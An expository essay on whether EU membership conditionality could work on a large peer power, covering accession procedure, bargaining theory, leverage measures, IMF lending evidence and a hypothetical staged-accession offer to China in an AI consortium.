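# Whether Membership Conditionality Can Work on a Large Peer Power

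## How the EU ties membership to reform

The European Union is an association of 27 states that share a single market, common institutions and a very large body of law. Six states founded its forerunner in 1958. Membership has since grown in seven rounds, the latest of which added Croatia in 2013. The United Kingdom is the only member to have left, in 2020. A state that wants to join must first change its own laws and institutions, sometimes deeply, and the existing members judge whether it has changed them enough. This is a form of membership conditionality, in which entry to an organisation, or each step towards entry, depends on the applicant first meeting stated conditions.

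The method owes its reputation mostly to the enlargements of 2004 and 2007, when twelve states joined, ten of them formerly communist. Lehne, Nechev and Grieveson (2025), in *Access Before Accession*, note that enlargement is still regarded as the EU's most effective foreign policy tool, although only Croatia has joined since. Nearly all of these applicants were far smaller and poorer than the EU. Whether the method depends on that difference is an open question, and it matters to anyone who wants to use the method on a state the size of China.

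### The steps to membership

Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, any European state that respects the Union's values may apply to the Council, where ministers of the member governments meet. The Council must decide unanimously, after consulting the Commission (the Union's executive) and obtaining the European Parliament's consent. The members and the applicant then agree on terms, and all of them must ratify the agreement. Hillion (2010), in *The Creeping Nationalisation of the EU Enlargement Policy*, traces how most of what an applicant goes through developed as practice around this short text, much of it in the 1990s.

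In practice, the Council first asks the Commission for an opinion. The Commission sends the applicant a questionnaire on its law in every field the Union regulates, and bases its opinion on the answers. If the opinion is favourable, the heads of state or government, meeting as the European Council, may declare the country a candidate. Candidate status does not by itself start talks. All the member governments must first agree on a negotiating framework.

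The Union divides its law into more than 30 chapters, each covering a policy field such as public procurement or the environment. The European Commission's *Steps towards joining* describes the procedure for each chapter. Commission officials first review the field with the candidate to see how far its law falls short, a stage called screening. The Commission may then recommend opening the chapter at once or only after the candidate meets certain conditions, called opening benchmarks. For most chapters the members also set closing benchmarks. Hillion explains that a candidate typically needs a plan or a strategy to meet an opening benchmark, and laws, working institutions and a record of enforcing the rules to meet a closing one. Even then the chapter closes only provisionally, and the members can reopen it if the candidate backslides. The chapters on courts, fundamental rights and policing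 now open early and close last, according to the European Parliament's *The Enlargement of the Union*, so a government cannot complete the easier chapters while postponing judicial reform.

Calling accession talks "negotiations" is slightly misleading, because applicants bargain mainly over timing and money: transitional periods, budget contributions and receipts, and safeguard clauses. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2000), when talks opened with Poland, Hungary and four other applicants in March 1998, the British foreign secretary, speaking for the Union's presidency, told them that they would have to accept EU law in full.

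These terms go into an accession treaty. The European Parliament and the Council approve it, all the governments sign it, and then each member state and the newcomer ratify it by parliamentary vote or referendum. Between signature and entry, the country may speak but not vote in EU bodies. On the day of entry it gets nearly all the benefits of membership at once, including a vote and access to funds many times larger than the aid it received as a candidate.

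Montenegro, with a little over 600,000 people, shows how long joining the EU can take. It applied in December 2008, became a candidate in December 2010 and began negotiations in June 2012. By the Commission's yearly report of 4 November 2026, it had opened all 33 of its chapters and provisionally closed 21. Member governments had also agreed to start drafting the accession treaty (European Commission, *Commission presents financial package for Montenegro's EU accession*, 2026). If the remaining chapters close in December, the treaty could be signed in June 2027 (Babel, *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement*, 2026). That would be more than eighteen years after the application, and the treaty would still have to be ratified. The Commission also wants a clause that would let the Union postpone entry, as a last resort, after serious setbacks (Libnanews, *Montenegro*, 2026).

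### What an applicant has to adopt

The body of law in those chapters is the *acquis communautaire*, French for roughly "what the Community has acquired". It includes the Union's common rules, standards and policies, and Lehne and colleagues put it at well over 100,000 pages. Copying it into national law is less work for the country than developing inspectors, regulators and courts able to enforce it.

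Besides the acquis, candidates must meet the broader Copenhagen criteria, set at the Copenhagen summit of June 1993. The European Council (1993) asked for stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also asked for a functioning market economy that could withstand competition inside the Union, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the aims of political, economic and monetary union. In the same passage, it promised that the associated countries of Central and Eastern Europe that wished to join "shall become members" as soon as they could satisfy the conditions.

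Phrases like "functioning market economy" are vague, and the Commission spent the following years defining them. Its 1997 opinion on Hungary considered whether market forces were free to balance supply and demand, and whether the legal system could enforce property rights. From 1998, the Union gave each candidate short- and medium-term priorities, and could review the candidate's aid if progress was too slow. The Commission published a report on each candidate's progress every year. The members had expected earlier applicants to fulfil the conditions but had otherwise left them alone. Hillion dates enlargement's change from a procedure into a policy to these years.

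One sentence in the Copenhagen text says that the Union's own "capacity to absorb new members" also counts. In 2006 the heads of government specified that this was not an additional criterion, as Riccardi reported at the time in *European Council says EU “absorption capacity” is not a criterion*. This offered limited reassurance, because a candidate can pass every test that applies to it and still be kept out if the Union has not reformed its voting rules or its budget, which only the members can do.

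### A veto at every step

Article 49 requires unanimity for the Council's decision on an application and, in effect, for the accession treaty. The member states have extended this requirement to nearly every step in between. Bruegel's *EU enlargement momentum risks falling victim to veto power* (2025) counts over 150 points in accession talks at which a single government could say no. Institut für Europäische Politik's *A Europe that acts* (2026) argues that this use of unanimity goes far beyond what the negotiating frameworks foresaw.

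The arrangement helps reform because a candidate has to satisfy the least satisfied government at each step. The members can leave one chapter unopened for a year, so they don't need to rely on a single large threat of exclusion, which they might hesitate to carry out. They have less leverage once the country joins. Hillion points out that the Union monitors members less than candidates, and that it lacks the tools to enforce on members some of what it demands of candidates, above all the protection of minorities.

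But a government with a veto can make demands unrelated to the criteria. Slovenia held up chapters in Croatia's talks over a border dispute. Greece blocked the start of talks with Macedonia for about ten years over the country's name. After the country became North Macedonia, Bulgaria raised objections about history and language. North Macedonia had still not adopted the constitutional amendments that would settle the Bulgarian dispute in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress*. Majority voting on the intermediate steps would help only partly. Bechev (2024) observes in *Can EU Enlargement Work?* that every member would keep its veto over the final treaty, and that a government outvoted at every earlier step would be more determined to use it.

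### The terms of the problem

Leverage is the power to make another state do what it otherwise would not, by offering or withholding something it wants. The EU mainly offers membership, with smaller rewards along the way such as candidate status, money, market access and visa-free travel.

An applicant's outside option is the best result it can get without joining. That could be a trade agreement, investment from another power, or carrying on as before.

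Adoption cost is the political and economic burden that meeting the conditions places on the applicant's government. A food-safety code costs money. Independent courts can be a much heavier burden because, as Bechev explains, they threaten the ruling group's access to power and resources and may send some of its members to prison. Even reforms that would make the country richer can be very damaging to the people who would have to pass them.

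Credibility is how far the applicant believes that compliance will bring entry and that non-compliance will bring exclusion. Conditionality needs both beliefs, though people tend to forget the threat of exclusion.

A little notation shows how these fit together. Let M be the value of membership to the government, O the value of its outside option and C the adoption cost. Let p be the chance of entry if it complies and q the chance of entry if it does not. A government that weighs only these things will comply when

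(p − q) × (M − O) > C.

If the applicant expects to get in whatever it does, p and q are equal, the left side is zero, and it has no reason to take on the burdens of reform. The same holds if it expects never to get in. This leaves out a lot, notably the smaller rewards along the way and the years between those burdens and the benefits, but it is enough to classify the arguments about size.

### Four ways in which size could matter

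A peer power is a state whose economy, technology or military strength is comparable to that of the club's leading member, or of the club itself. Britain was arguably one when it joined in 1973, two decades before the EU began supervising reform in applicant states. The largest applicant whose reforms the EU has supervised is Turkey, and its membership talks have made no progress since 2018. An applicant's size can weaken the EU's leverage in at least four ways, and people discussing large applicants easily confuse them.

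The applicant may have better alternatives, which raises O. The Union's economy is about a hundred times that of the Western Balkans, so hardly any other arrangement could replace full access for Montenegro. A state with a huge home market and many trading partners has more alternatives. Population is only a rough guide to how many a state has. Moldova and Georgia are both small, yet by Bechev's figures the Union takes over 65 per cent of Moldova's exports and accounts for only 21 per cent of Georgia's trade.

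Existing members also have more to lose from admitting a large state, and this lowers p. The clearest loss is in voting power, because most EU laws need the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. The population figures in Ehin's *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* imply that Turkey's 85 million people would make up about 16 per cent of a Union that included it. Montenegro would make up less than 0.2 per cent. Large states also raise greater concerns about money and migration. In 2004 the European Council decided that talks with candidates whose entry could have "substantial financial consequences" could not end before the Union had settled its budget for the years from 2014. France wrote a referendum on new members into its constitution, with a cut-off date that exempted Croatia but not Turkey, though parliament can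 now waive the referendum by a three-fifths vote. Such rules give an applicant reason to doubt that reform will lead to membership.

The harm that exclusion does to the members themselves also raises q. If leaving a country outside endangers the club, the threat to do so is weaker, and the applicant may hope to enter on easier terms. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 convinced EU governments that a grey zone on their eastern border threatened them too. Lehne and colleagues see an obvious tension between the wish to enlarge quickly for that reason and the time that reforms take. The larger the state, the more harm it can presumably do or suffer outside.

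Last, the applicant's government and public may think it beneath their country's rank to take rules from others. This belongs mostly under C, since a leader who accepts foreign rules suffers politically at home, though it could also reduce M if membership itself looks like a demotion. Small states can feel this too. Lehne and colleagues write that decades of "followership" breed cynicism or resentment in candidate countries, especially when the reward is repeatedly delayed. The claim that a great power feels this so strongly that no reward would compensate needs separate evidence.

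A large state won't necessarily show all four, and each calls for a different remedy. A bigger reward, for example, does nothing for an applicant that doesn't believe the promise will be kept. Turkey's candidacy, Russia's dealings with Western institutions in the 1990s and China's entry into the World Trade Organization each tested some of the four.

The AI question has the same form. Suppose that a group of states jointly built the most capable AI systems, in a consortium with shared control, and offered China entry in steps, each with its own conditions and benefits. This kind of entry is known as staged accession, and think tanks have also proposed it for the Union's present candidates. No such AI consortium exists, and nobody has made China such an offer. China would be a peer power to any group that could plausibly make one, and it has its own AI industry to fall back on. The question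 is whether conditions on entry could still change what China does and, if not, which of the four would be the reason.

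## The view that leverage needs a small, dependent applicant

The simplest explanation of the EU's record in the east is that the applicants needed the Union far more than it needed them. Most were small and poor, and they had no alternative nearly as good as membership. M − O was therefore very large for their governments, which could bear a high adoption cost and still gain from joining. If this is the whole explanation, even well-designed entry conditions will have little effect on a state that can manage well enough outside.

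### Why the applicants conceded so much

Moravcsik and Vachudova made this argument in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement* in 2002, when as many as ten applicants were about to finish their talks. They begin with the general claim that when governments bargain, those who want an agreement most concede most to get it. An invented example shows why. Suppose membership is worth 10 to the applicant and 2 to the existing members, and they disagree about a farming rule worth 1 to whichever side gets its way. An applicant that walks out over the rule gives up 10 to save 1, while the members would give up only 2. Both sides would rather settle, but the applicant has much more to lose if the talks fail, and both sides know this, so the applicant gives way. It could give way on nine such rules and still gain from joining.

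Leverage can work without threats against the applicant. Moravcsik and Vachudova (2002), in *Bargaining Among Unequals*, distinguish this kind of power from sanctions and military force, which they think no government could credibly threaten inside the EU. This power depends on asymmetric interdependence, a relationship in which both sides gain but one would lose much more if it ended. The countries that benefit most from a deal often feel they negotiated badly, because they made most of the concessions. Moravcsik and Vachudova use this point against critics who took the harsh terms as proof that enlargement was unjust.

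They argue that, other things being equal, the smallest economies want agreement most, because a firm with a tiny home market gains more from a huge new one than a firm that already has millions of customers. Their historical example is the Treaty of Rome, which set up the EU's forerunner in the 1950s. The Netherlands, whose foreign minister had first proposed the customs union, gained most from it per head and made the largest concessions. Dutch politicians attacked the treaty fiercely, but rejecting it was never a realistic option. France was large and economically uncompetitive. Until the last moment it might have refused to ratify, and it got almost everything it asked for.

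The eastern candidates fitted this pattern better than nearly any earlier group. Moravcsik and Vachudova compare the gross national product (GNP, a measure of output close to GDP) of the applicants in each round with that of the existing members:

| Applicants | Combined GNP as a share of the members' | GNP per head as a share of the members' |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Ireland, Denmark (1973) | 20% | 79% |
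| Greece (1981) | 2% | 48% |
| Spain, Portugal (1986) | 7% | 42% |
| Austria, Finland, Sweden (1995) | 8% | 115% |
| Poland, Hungary, Czech Republic, Slovenia, Estonia | 3% | 20% |
| All twelve applicants of 2002 | 5% | 14% |

The eastern group's economy was roughly as large relative to the Union's as Mexico's was relative to that of the United States. Among the Union's enlargements, only Greece, which entered alone, had a smaller relative economy.

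These ratios describe size, but the argument also depends on the candidates having gained more from enlargement than the members did. Moravcsik and Vachudova rely on estimates by Baldwin, Francois and Portes (1997), who expected enlargement to bring the newcomers between 23 and 50 billion euros in the long run and the fifteen existing members about 10 billion. The newcomers' combined economy was about a twentieth the size of the members', so their gain was roughly fifty to a hundred times larger in proportion. The estimates date from well before entry and cover only economic effects, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion.

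The candidates' alternative to membership was also poor, partly because of choices the Union had made. The association agreements of the early 1990s gave them easier trade without membership, but delayed the removal of barriers on steel, textiles, chemicals and farm produce, the goods these countries could sell. Staying out also became less attractive as others moved ahead, since foreign investors favoured the countries on track to join. A government deciding whether to comply therefore had to compare membership with being left outside while its neighbours joined, which was much worse than the status quo.

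The candidates accepted terms they had little part in writing. They took on the whole acquis, including rules that suited neither their circumstances nor economies just emerging from communism, as well as standards on minorities that the members had never set for themselves. They paid for this out of thin budgets, which left less for health and education. Towards the end, the members added conditions that served their own interests more narrowly. New members would get smaller farm subsidies and regional funds than earlier poor entrants had received, with total payments capped at 4 per cent of their GDP. Their citizens would wait up to seven years for the right to work anywhere in the Union. Moravcsik and Vachudova concede that the inspections were "a tough blow for national pride", but all of these governments continued with accession.

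This is stronger evidence about the terms of entry than about domestic reform. No applicant would choose a capped subsidy, so accepting one is clearly a concession, but many people in these countries wanted an independent civil service anyway. Moravcsik and Vachudova say that much of what the EU demanded was part of any successful move to a market economy. If so, C was lower than the length of the acquis suggests, and the Union may have needed less leverage than it had. Still, they think that without EU pressure the elites in charge of slower reforms would have taken more for themselves, and they point out that the candidates that reformed fastest also grew fastest. But countries with better prospects may have reformed faster for domestic reasons, so the comparison can't show how much the Union caused.

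The applicants' small size also made the members more willing to admit them. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig argued that enlargement went against the members' material interests, and that years of speeches about a united Europe had trapped them into it. Moravcsik and Vachudova reply that newcomers with less than 5 per cent of the Union's GDP could not cost it very much, so the members could act on their ideals at little expense. They may well be right about the cost. If so, the candidates' smallness raised p, their chance of entry if they complied, as well as M − O. We can't tell from a record made up mostly of small applicants which of these effects did more to produce reform.

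A weak applicant can sometimes improve its position by pointing to its own voters. Poland warned that its referendum on joining might fail if its farmers got much lower payments than farmers in existing member states. Moravcsik and Vachudova allow that this might have given the candidates some extra leverage. France had a similar but stronger position in the 1950s, when there was a real possibility that it would say no.

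### From trade dependence to a measure of leverage

The idea that dependence gives power is much older than eastern enlargement. Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, applied it to trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the 1930s, Germany had drawn the small states of south-eastern Europe into trade that mattered a great deal to them and little to Germany. Germany could stop the trade without much harm to itself, which gave it influence over governments that depended on it.

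Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye generalised the point in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), which Moravcsik and Vachudova cite for their basic claim about bargaining. Keohane and Nye distinguish between sensitivity and vulnerability. A country is sensitive to a break in relations if it hurts the country at once, and vulnerable if it still hurts after the country has had time to adjust. A large economy that loses a foreign supplier might have a terrible year and then build its own replacement. It would be sensitive but not very vulnerable, and a threat to cut it off would lose force with time.

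Testing any of this across countries requires a way to identify in advance which governments outsiders can push. Levitsky and Way provide one in *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010). They followed 35 governments between 1990 and 2008 that held real elections but tilted them heavily in their own favour, for example by controlling television or harassing opponents. They wanted to explain why only some of these countries became democracies, and one possible explanation was that the West had more leverage over some than others.

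The book's appendix, *Measuring Leverage*, gives the rules for sorting countries. Western leverage over a state is low if the state meets any one of these conditions:

- its GDP in 1995 was more than $100 billion;
- it produced more than a million barrels of crude oil a day in 1995;
- it had nuclear weapons, or the capacity to use them, between 1990 and 1995.

Leverage is medium if a state meets none of these criteria but had a GDP of $50 to $100 billion or produced at least 200,000 barrels a day. It is also medium if the United States or the EU had a major security concern there that competed with promoting democracy, or if the government had a "Black Knight". A Black Knight is a major power outside the EU and the United States, such as Russia or China, that supplies the overwhelming share of a country's bilateral aid, if that aid is at least 1 per cent of GDP. Leverage is high for all other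 states.

Each of these conditions raises O or protects it from outside pressure. A big economy can absorb the loss of aid or trade, buyers of oil are reluctant to punish the seller, nobody wants to destabilise a nuclear state, and a Black Knight can replace what the West withdraws.

Levitsky and Way did not find that high leverage was enough. They report in *International Linkage and Democratization* that diplomatic pressure and conditionality were rarely sufficient by themselves to democratise an autocracy. Linkage, their word for the density of a country's social, economic and other ties to the West, mattered more consistently. Where these ties were dense, as in Eastern Europe and the Americas, abuse of power had such serious external consequences that rulers tended to give up office rather than crack down. According to an earlier paper on the same cases (Levitsky and Way 2006), the outcome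 in countries with thin ties depended mainly on how strong the ruling party and the state were.

Two of their cases show that a country can be high in leverage and low in linkage, or the reverse. Zimbabwe had a small economy, little or no oil and no nuclear weapons, yet its government became more authoritarian. Mexico produced far more than a million barrels of oil a day, which puts it in the low-leverage category, but it had unusually dense ties to the United States and it became a democracy. These cases count against the simplest version of the size view, that outsiders can change small states but not large ones.

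### Five countries against the thresholds

The same rules can sort the countries most relevant here. The table below takes GDP from the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Poland* and its matching series for Turkey, Russia and Estonia. For China, the IMF's *Nominal Gross Domestic Product for China* gives 6.16 trillion yuan in 1995, or about $740 billion at that year's exchange rate of roughly 8.35 yuan to the dollar.

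| Country | GDP in 1995 | Over a million barrels of oil a day | Nuclear weapons | Western leverage by these rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | $4.5 billion | No | No | High |
| Poland | $142.8 billion | No | No | Low |
| Turkey | $234.7 billion | No | No | Low |
| Russia | $395.5 billion | Yes | Yes | Low |
| China | about $740 billion | Yes | Yes | Low |

The rules classify Estonia, Russia and China as most people would expect, but they put Poland and Turkey in the same category as Russia and China. Poland adopted the acquis and joined the EU in 2004, and Turkey passed a long series of reforms in the early 2000s in the hope of opening accession talks.

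Neither is a borderline case in 1995, and the margins are wide even if the Bank has revised its figures since Levitsky and Way did their work. But the cut-off itself is rather arbitrary. Poland's GDP would have put it in the medium category in 1993, at $96 billion, but not in 1994, at $111 billion, and the country did not become harder to influence in that year. Its economy grew to $256 billion by the year it joined, and it adopted EU law at great speed throughout that period.

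It would be unfair to treat this as a refutation of Levitsky and Way, because only one of the five countries, Russia, is among their 35 cases. They exclude China because they class it as fully authoritarian, with no national elections to distort, and Estonia, Poland and Turkey are not in the sample either. Their rules also identify governments that can withstand punishment, such as the loss of aid or diplomatic isolation, whereas the EU mostly offered its candidates a reward. A country with an economy big enough to survive sanctions may still gain a great deal from joining the single market, so a large GDP is some evidence about O but almost none about M.

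Poland had about thirty times Estonia's GDP, yet both went through the same EU accession procedure and accepted the same body of law. This counts against treating a country's absolute size as a sign that membership conditions won't work on it.

### Size relative to the club

Defenders of the size view can draw a good reply from Moravcsik and Vachudova, whose table compares the applicants with the club. They never claimed that applicants must be small in dollars, and Poland was tiny relative to the club. According to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Central Europe and the Baltics*, the region produced $394.8 billion in 1995, of which Poland accounted for 36 per cent. If the region came to no more than 5 per cent of the Union's economy, Poland came to less than 2 per cent. Turkey would have been about 3 per cent. These are rough upper limits, since the Bank's region does not quite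 match the twelve applicants and the dates differ, but they are enough to show that neither country was anywhere near the Union's equal.

Levitsky and Way have moved in this direction too. In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020), they write that Western pressure in the 1990s made open dictatorship too difficult for all but a few states, usually those with nuclear weapons, oil or "vast domestic markets". A vast market is a much more demanding test than a GDP of $100 billion, and Poland in 1995 would surely fail it. They add that pressure was strongest where linkage to the West and dependence on it were both high, as in East-Central Europe. On this account, Poland's dense ties to its western neighbours outweighed whatever protection its size gave it.

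Relative size accounts for Poland and Turkey well enough, but not for Russia. In 1995 Russia's economy was almost exactly as large as those of Central Europe and the Baltics combined. If being 5 per cent of the Union's economy made the eastern applicants easy to influence as a group, Russia's economic size can't explain why it would have been hard to influence. China, measured the same way, was below 10 per cent of the Union's economy, a smaller share than Britain, Ireland and Denmark together had in 1973. Some factor other than GDP must distinguish Russia and China from Poland and Turkey.

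In the table, Russia and China pass the oil and nuclear tests as well as the GDP test, whereas Poland and Turkey pass only the GDP test, so a version of the rules without GDP would sort all five countries as expected. That is suggestive, but five countries are very few, and the Union never offered Russia or China membership, so neither could show whether it would reform in order to join. Nuclear weapons may also matter less for their effect on bargaining than for their effect on how a country sees its own rank, which is a separate argument.

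Judged by relative size, conditionality looks much less likely to work on China today than it did in 1995. China's economy is now close to the EU's in size, which has never been true of an applicant for membership. The nearest precedents in Moravcsik and Vachudova's account are France in the 1950s and Britain in 1973, both large compared with the other members. In their negotiations, France got nearly all it wanted, while Britain gave way on one demand after another and, although relatively poor, ended up paying much more into the Union's budget than it received.

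Moravcsik and Vachudova's theory can explain the difference, because it depends on how much each government wanted agreement, and size is only one influence on that. France could credibly have refused the treaty. The British government wanted to join a market that already existed and was going ahead without it. On this reading, a large applicant may accept hard terms if it badly wants something only the club can provide. But France also had the advantage of helping to write the rules, whereas Britain was applying to a club whose rules others had settled. The comparison can't separate that advantage from France's greater willingness to walk away.

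## The view that leverage needs a believable promise

An applicant that badly needs to join a club may still refuse to reform if it expects the members to keep it out regardless. In *Governance by conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) compared how the eastern candidates adopted EU rules in many policy areas, and concluded that the results depended on how credible the Union's conditions were and how burdensome the rules were at home. If credibility matters this much, a large state might also respond to conditions, provided the club could convince it that only reform would bring entry.

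### What makes a government comply

In Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's external incentives model, accession is a bargain in which a government complies if it values the reward more than what it must give up to earn it. Like Moravcsik and Vachudova, they assume that the side that needs agreement less has more power. In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017), they restate the four factors they think determine whether the weaker side reforms.

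The conditions have to be clear, because a government that can't tell what the EU wants will delay, do too little or take the wrong measures. The reward has to be large and come soon enough to matter to the people in office. The reforms have to be politically bearable, which usually means that they must not lose the government an election or a coalition partner, or provoke a group strong enough to block them. Some governments gain from EU demands, because they can use them to push through changes they wanted anyway.

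The remaining factor is credibility, which is fragile because the applicant has to reform before it gets the reward. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, superior bargaining power makes the threat of exclusion more credible and the promise of entry less so. The less the Union would gain from admitting a country, and the fewer alternatives that country has, the easier it is to believe that the Union would leave it outside. But members with little to gain may also lose interest in admitting the country once it has complied. This complicates the dependence argument, which holds that a more lopsided relationship gives the club more leverage. As the Union invests in preparing a candidate during the talks, the promise becomes easier to believe and the threat becomes harder to believe.

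### Two refusals that look the same

As before, M is the value of membership, O the outside option, C the adoption cost and p the chance of entry after complying. Suppose for now that the government sees no chance of entry without complying, so q is zero.

A government that complies pays C for certain. It then gets M with probability p, and with probability 1 − p it falls back on O, which is still available if the members refuse entry. Its expected result is pM + (1 − p)O − C. If it doesn't comply, it simply gets O. Complying is therefore better when

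p × (M − O) > C.

Here are three applicants with invented numbers:

| Applicant | M | O | C | p | p × (M − O) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alternatives, trusts the promise | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 7.2 | Complies |
| Good alternatives, trusts the promise | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | Refuses |
| Poor alternatives, doubts the promise | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.4 | Refuses |

An outsider can see that neither government will reform but can't observe what either expects, even though the two need different remedies. If the doubting government put its chances of entry at 0.4 instead of 0.3, the left side would rise to 3.2 and the government would comply. A firmer promise would not move the government with good alternatives, because even if it were certain of entry, the left side would be 3, which only equals the cost. The club would have to offer that government more or ask less of it.

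A single refusal is therefore poor evidence about the effect of a country's size. Turkey is hard to interpret because it had better alternatives than most eastern candidates and also better reason to doubt the Union's promise of membership.

### When the EU's conditions worked

Telling the two explanations apart requires cases in which credibility changed while other things stayed roughly the same. The 2017 review looks at the eastern countries after they had joined, when the Union had already handed over its main reward, and at the later candidates in the Western Balkans and Turkey. It draws on existing studies, some of them by the reviewers themselves. In words, its overall ratings are:

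| Countries and period | Reward or penalty | Credibility | Adoption cost | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern candidates before entry | Very large | High | Moderate | Good |
| Eastern members after entry, market rules | Small | High | Low | Good |
| Eastern members after entry, democracy | Large | Weak threat | High | Poor |
| Western Balkans and Turkey before entry | Very large | Weak promise | High | Poor |

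Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier conclude that credibility is the core resource of the EU's method. The ratings alone don't establish this, because adoption cost is high in both rows where compliance is poor. Governments in the Western Balkans may have complied poorly simply because they had more to lose from honest courts.

The newcomers' good record on market rules also fits the model poorly. Once a country has joined, the Union can only take its government to court and ask for a fine, a far smaller penalty than exclusion. Yet between 2008 and 2015 most newcomers received fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than most older members. The main exception was Poland, the largest newcomer. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier think Poland's record fits the idea that powerful states worry less about a reputation for breaking rules, though one country is weak evidence.

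Changes within a single country are more informative. Macedonia was small, and its region depended heavily on the EU. In 2016 the EU accounted for almost 75 per cent of the Western Balkans' trade, while the region supplied about 1 per cent of EU imports. After applying in 2004, Macedonia passed so many laws in line with EU rules that the Commission repeatedly recommended opening talks, but from 2009 Greece blocked them over the country's name. Reform slowed from 2010, then picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a new dialogue with the EU seemed likely to get round the dispute. Nikola Gruevski's government was also tightening its grip on the state in these years, so it probably had more to lose from reform. But it's hard to see why it would have had less to lose just for those months. The brief recovery suggests that the government was responding to its chances of entry.

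Other governments made politically difficult concessions when the reward was near. When the Union made the opening of talks with Croatia depend on the arrest of Ante Gotovina, a general suspected of war crimes, the Croatian government cooperated with the international tribunal. In late 2010, with the talks nearly over, Croatia pursued Ivo Sanader, a former prime minister from the governing party, for corruption. In 2011 the Union told Serbia that it would get no further without a constructive dialogue with Kosovo. The Serbian government complied, and the Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status. These cases show that a near and believable reward can outweigh a high C, but not that it could outweigh a high O, because none of these countries had a good alternative.

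The threat of exclusion can fail against small states too. Tzifakis and Vasdoka, in *A Strategic–Relational Approach to European Union Enlargement*, point out that between 2015 and 2022 the EU opened 22 chapters with Serbia and 17 with Montenegro, although the Commission was reporting that reform had stalled. Leaders in the region learned that they could ignore the EU's demands with little consequence. Some also tried to set their own conditions, which Tzifakis and Vasdoka call "reversed conditionality". Serbia's leaders, for example, used the prospect of a full alliance with Russia to discourage the EU from objecting to their treatment of democracy at home. The EU temporarily dropped several reform requests under this kind of pressure, but the requirements for membership itself hardly changed.

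Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier judge that the threat to withhold membership was about as credible in the Western Balkans as in the east. They may be right even if a government could expect to reach the next stage without reform, since it could still doubt that it would ever be admitted that way.

Inside the Union, the threat is weaker still. Governments can suspend some of another member's rights for serious breaches of democratic values, but only if all the other governments agree that a breach exists. The EU was unable to reverse the concentration of power in Hungary after 2010, even though Hungary has only about ten million people. Romania's government did mostly give way after it broke the rule of law to impeach an unpopular president, but it had less to lose by backing down because he was unlikely to win re-election anyway.

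It is uncertain how far these findings would apply to a peer power. In the journal version of *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2019) concede that the model started from generally favourable background conditions without specifying them. One was presumably that the Union was much stronger than any applicant.

### When members can afford to refuse

A threat of exclusion convinces an applicant only if keeping it out would cost the members less than admitting it unreformed. The promise has a similar requirement: letting in a reformed applicant must cost them less than keeping it out. If we count costs after subtracting whatever the members gain, conditionality needs

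cost of admitting it reformed < cost of excluding it < cost of admitting it unreformed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that admitting a country would do the members 2 units of harm if it had reformed and 8 if it had not. If excluding it does them 1 unit of harm, they would rather keep it out even after it reforms, so its government has no reason to trust a promise of membership. If excluding it does them 10, they would admit it unreformed, so its government can wait instead of reforming. If excluding it does them 5, they would admit it only after reform, so both the promise of membership and the threat of exclusion are believable.

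A large state is likely to make all three outcomes worse for the members. It takes more votes once inside, can do more harm from outside, and does more damage as a member if it ignores the rules. Size alone therefore doesn't tell us whether excluding the state would still be worse for them than admitting it reformed, but better than admitting it unreformed. That depends partly on whether reform removes what the members fear. Reform makes the country much easier to admit if they fear corrupt courts, but it changes very little if they fear losing votes in the Council, and conditions then have little chance of working.

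A weak threat can prevent reform just as a weak promise can. Suppose an applicant with poor alternatives trusts the promise (p = 0.9) but thinks it has a 0.6 chance of getting in without reform. Complying raises its chance of membership by only 0.3, so the benefit is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. This is again below the cost of 3, so the result is the same as for the applicant that doubted the promise.

### How the IMF treated important borrowers

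No peer of the Union has gone through supervised accession, so evidence on threats against important states must come from elsewhere. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty. It pays in instalments and can withhold the next one if a government misses its targets, such as those for credit or currency reserves. In the 1990s it made loan agreements of this kind with nearly every post-communist state. Stone (2002), in *Lending Credibility*, asked how much influence these agreements gave the IMF over those states' policies.

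Stone built a game-theoretic model and tested it on monthly data for 26 countries over the 1990s. He also wrote detailed histories of Poland, Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria, for which he interviewed policymakers and negotiators. In the model, every government is sometimes tempted to break its agreement with the Fund, and only the government knows how strongly. It breaks the agreement if the temptation outweighs the loss it expects when the Fund stops lending and investors stay away.

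Every suspension harms the Fund, because its main shareholders press it to go easy on countries they care about. The more important the borrower, the greater the harm. If the Fund lets a violation pass, however, it loses its reputation for enforcement with all its borrowers, a loss that is the same whichever country it spared.

The Fund can therefore threaten a minor borrower with a much longer suspension. Suppose the Fund values its reputation at 12, and loses 1 for each month it doesn't lend to Bulgaria and 4 for each month it doesn't lend to Russia. (These numbers are invented, and Stone's model is more elaborate.) The Fund could then hold out against Bulgaria for up to a year but against Russia for only three months, and the Russian government would know this.

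In Stone's version, the Fund makes ordinary borrowers return to their original targets before it lends again. It settles for some improvement from more important borrowers and lends to the most important whatever they do. Governments that expect only a short suspension break their agreements more often. Surprisingly, this implies that among the borrowers the Fund does punish, the more important ones lose their loans more often, though for shorter periods.

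The data supported the central prediction. Large countries, and countries that received a lot of American aid, had their suspended loans restored sooner. The Fund suspended lending to Russia repeatedly but never for long. While researching Bulgaria's dealings with the Fund, Stone came across the retort "Bulgaria is not Russia" more than once.

Stone (2000), in *Reforming the IMF?*, also reports that governments facing weaker sanctions ran higher deficits and had higher inflation, even after he allowed for domestic politics. Inflation differed more between a very large country such as Russia and a very small one such as Slovakia than between a very left-wing government and a very right-wing one. He still found that the Fund reduced inflation somewhat even in the largest countries, where its threat was weak.

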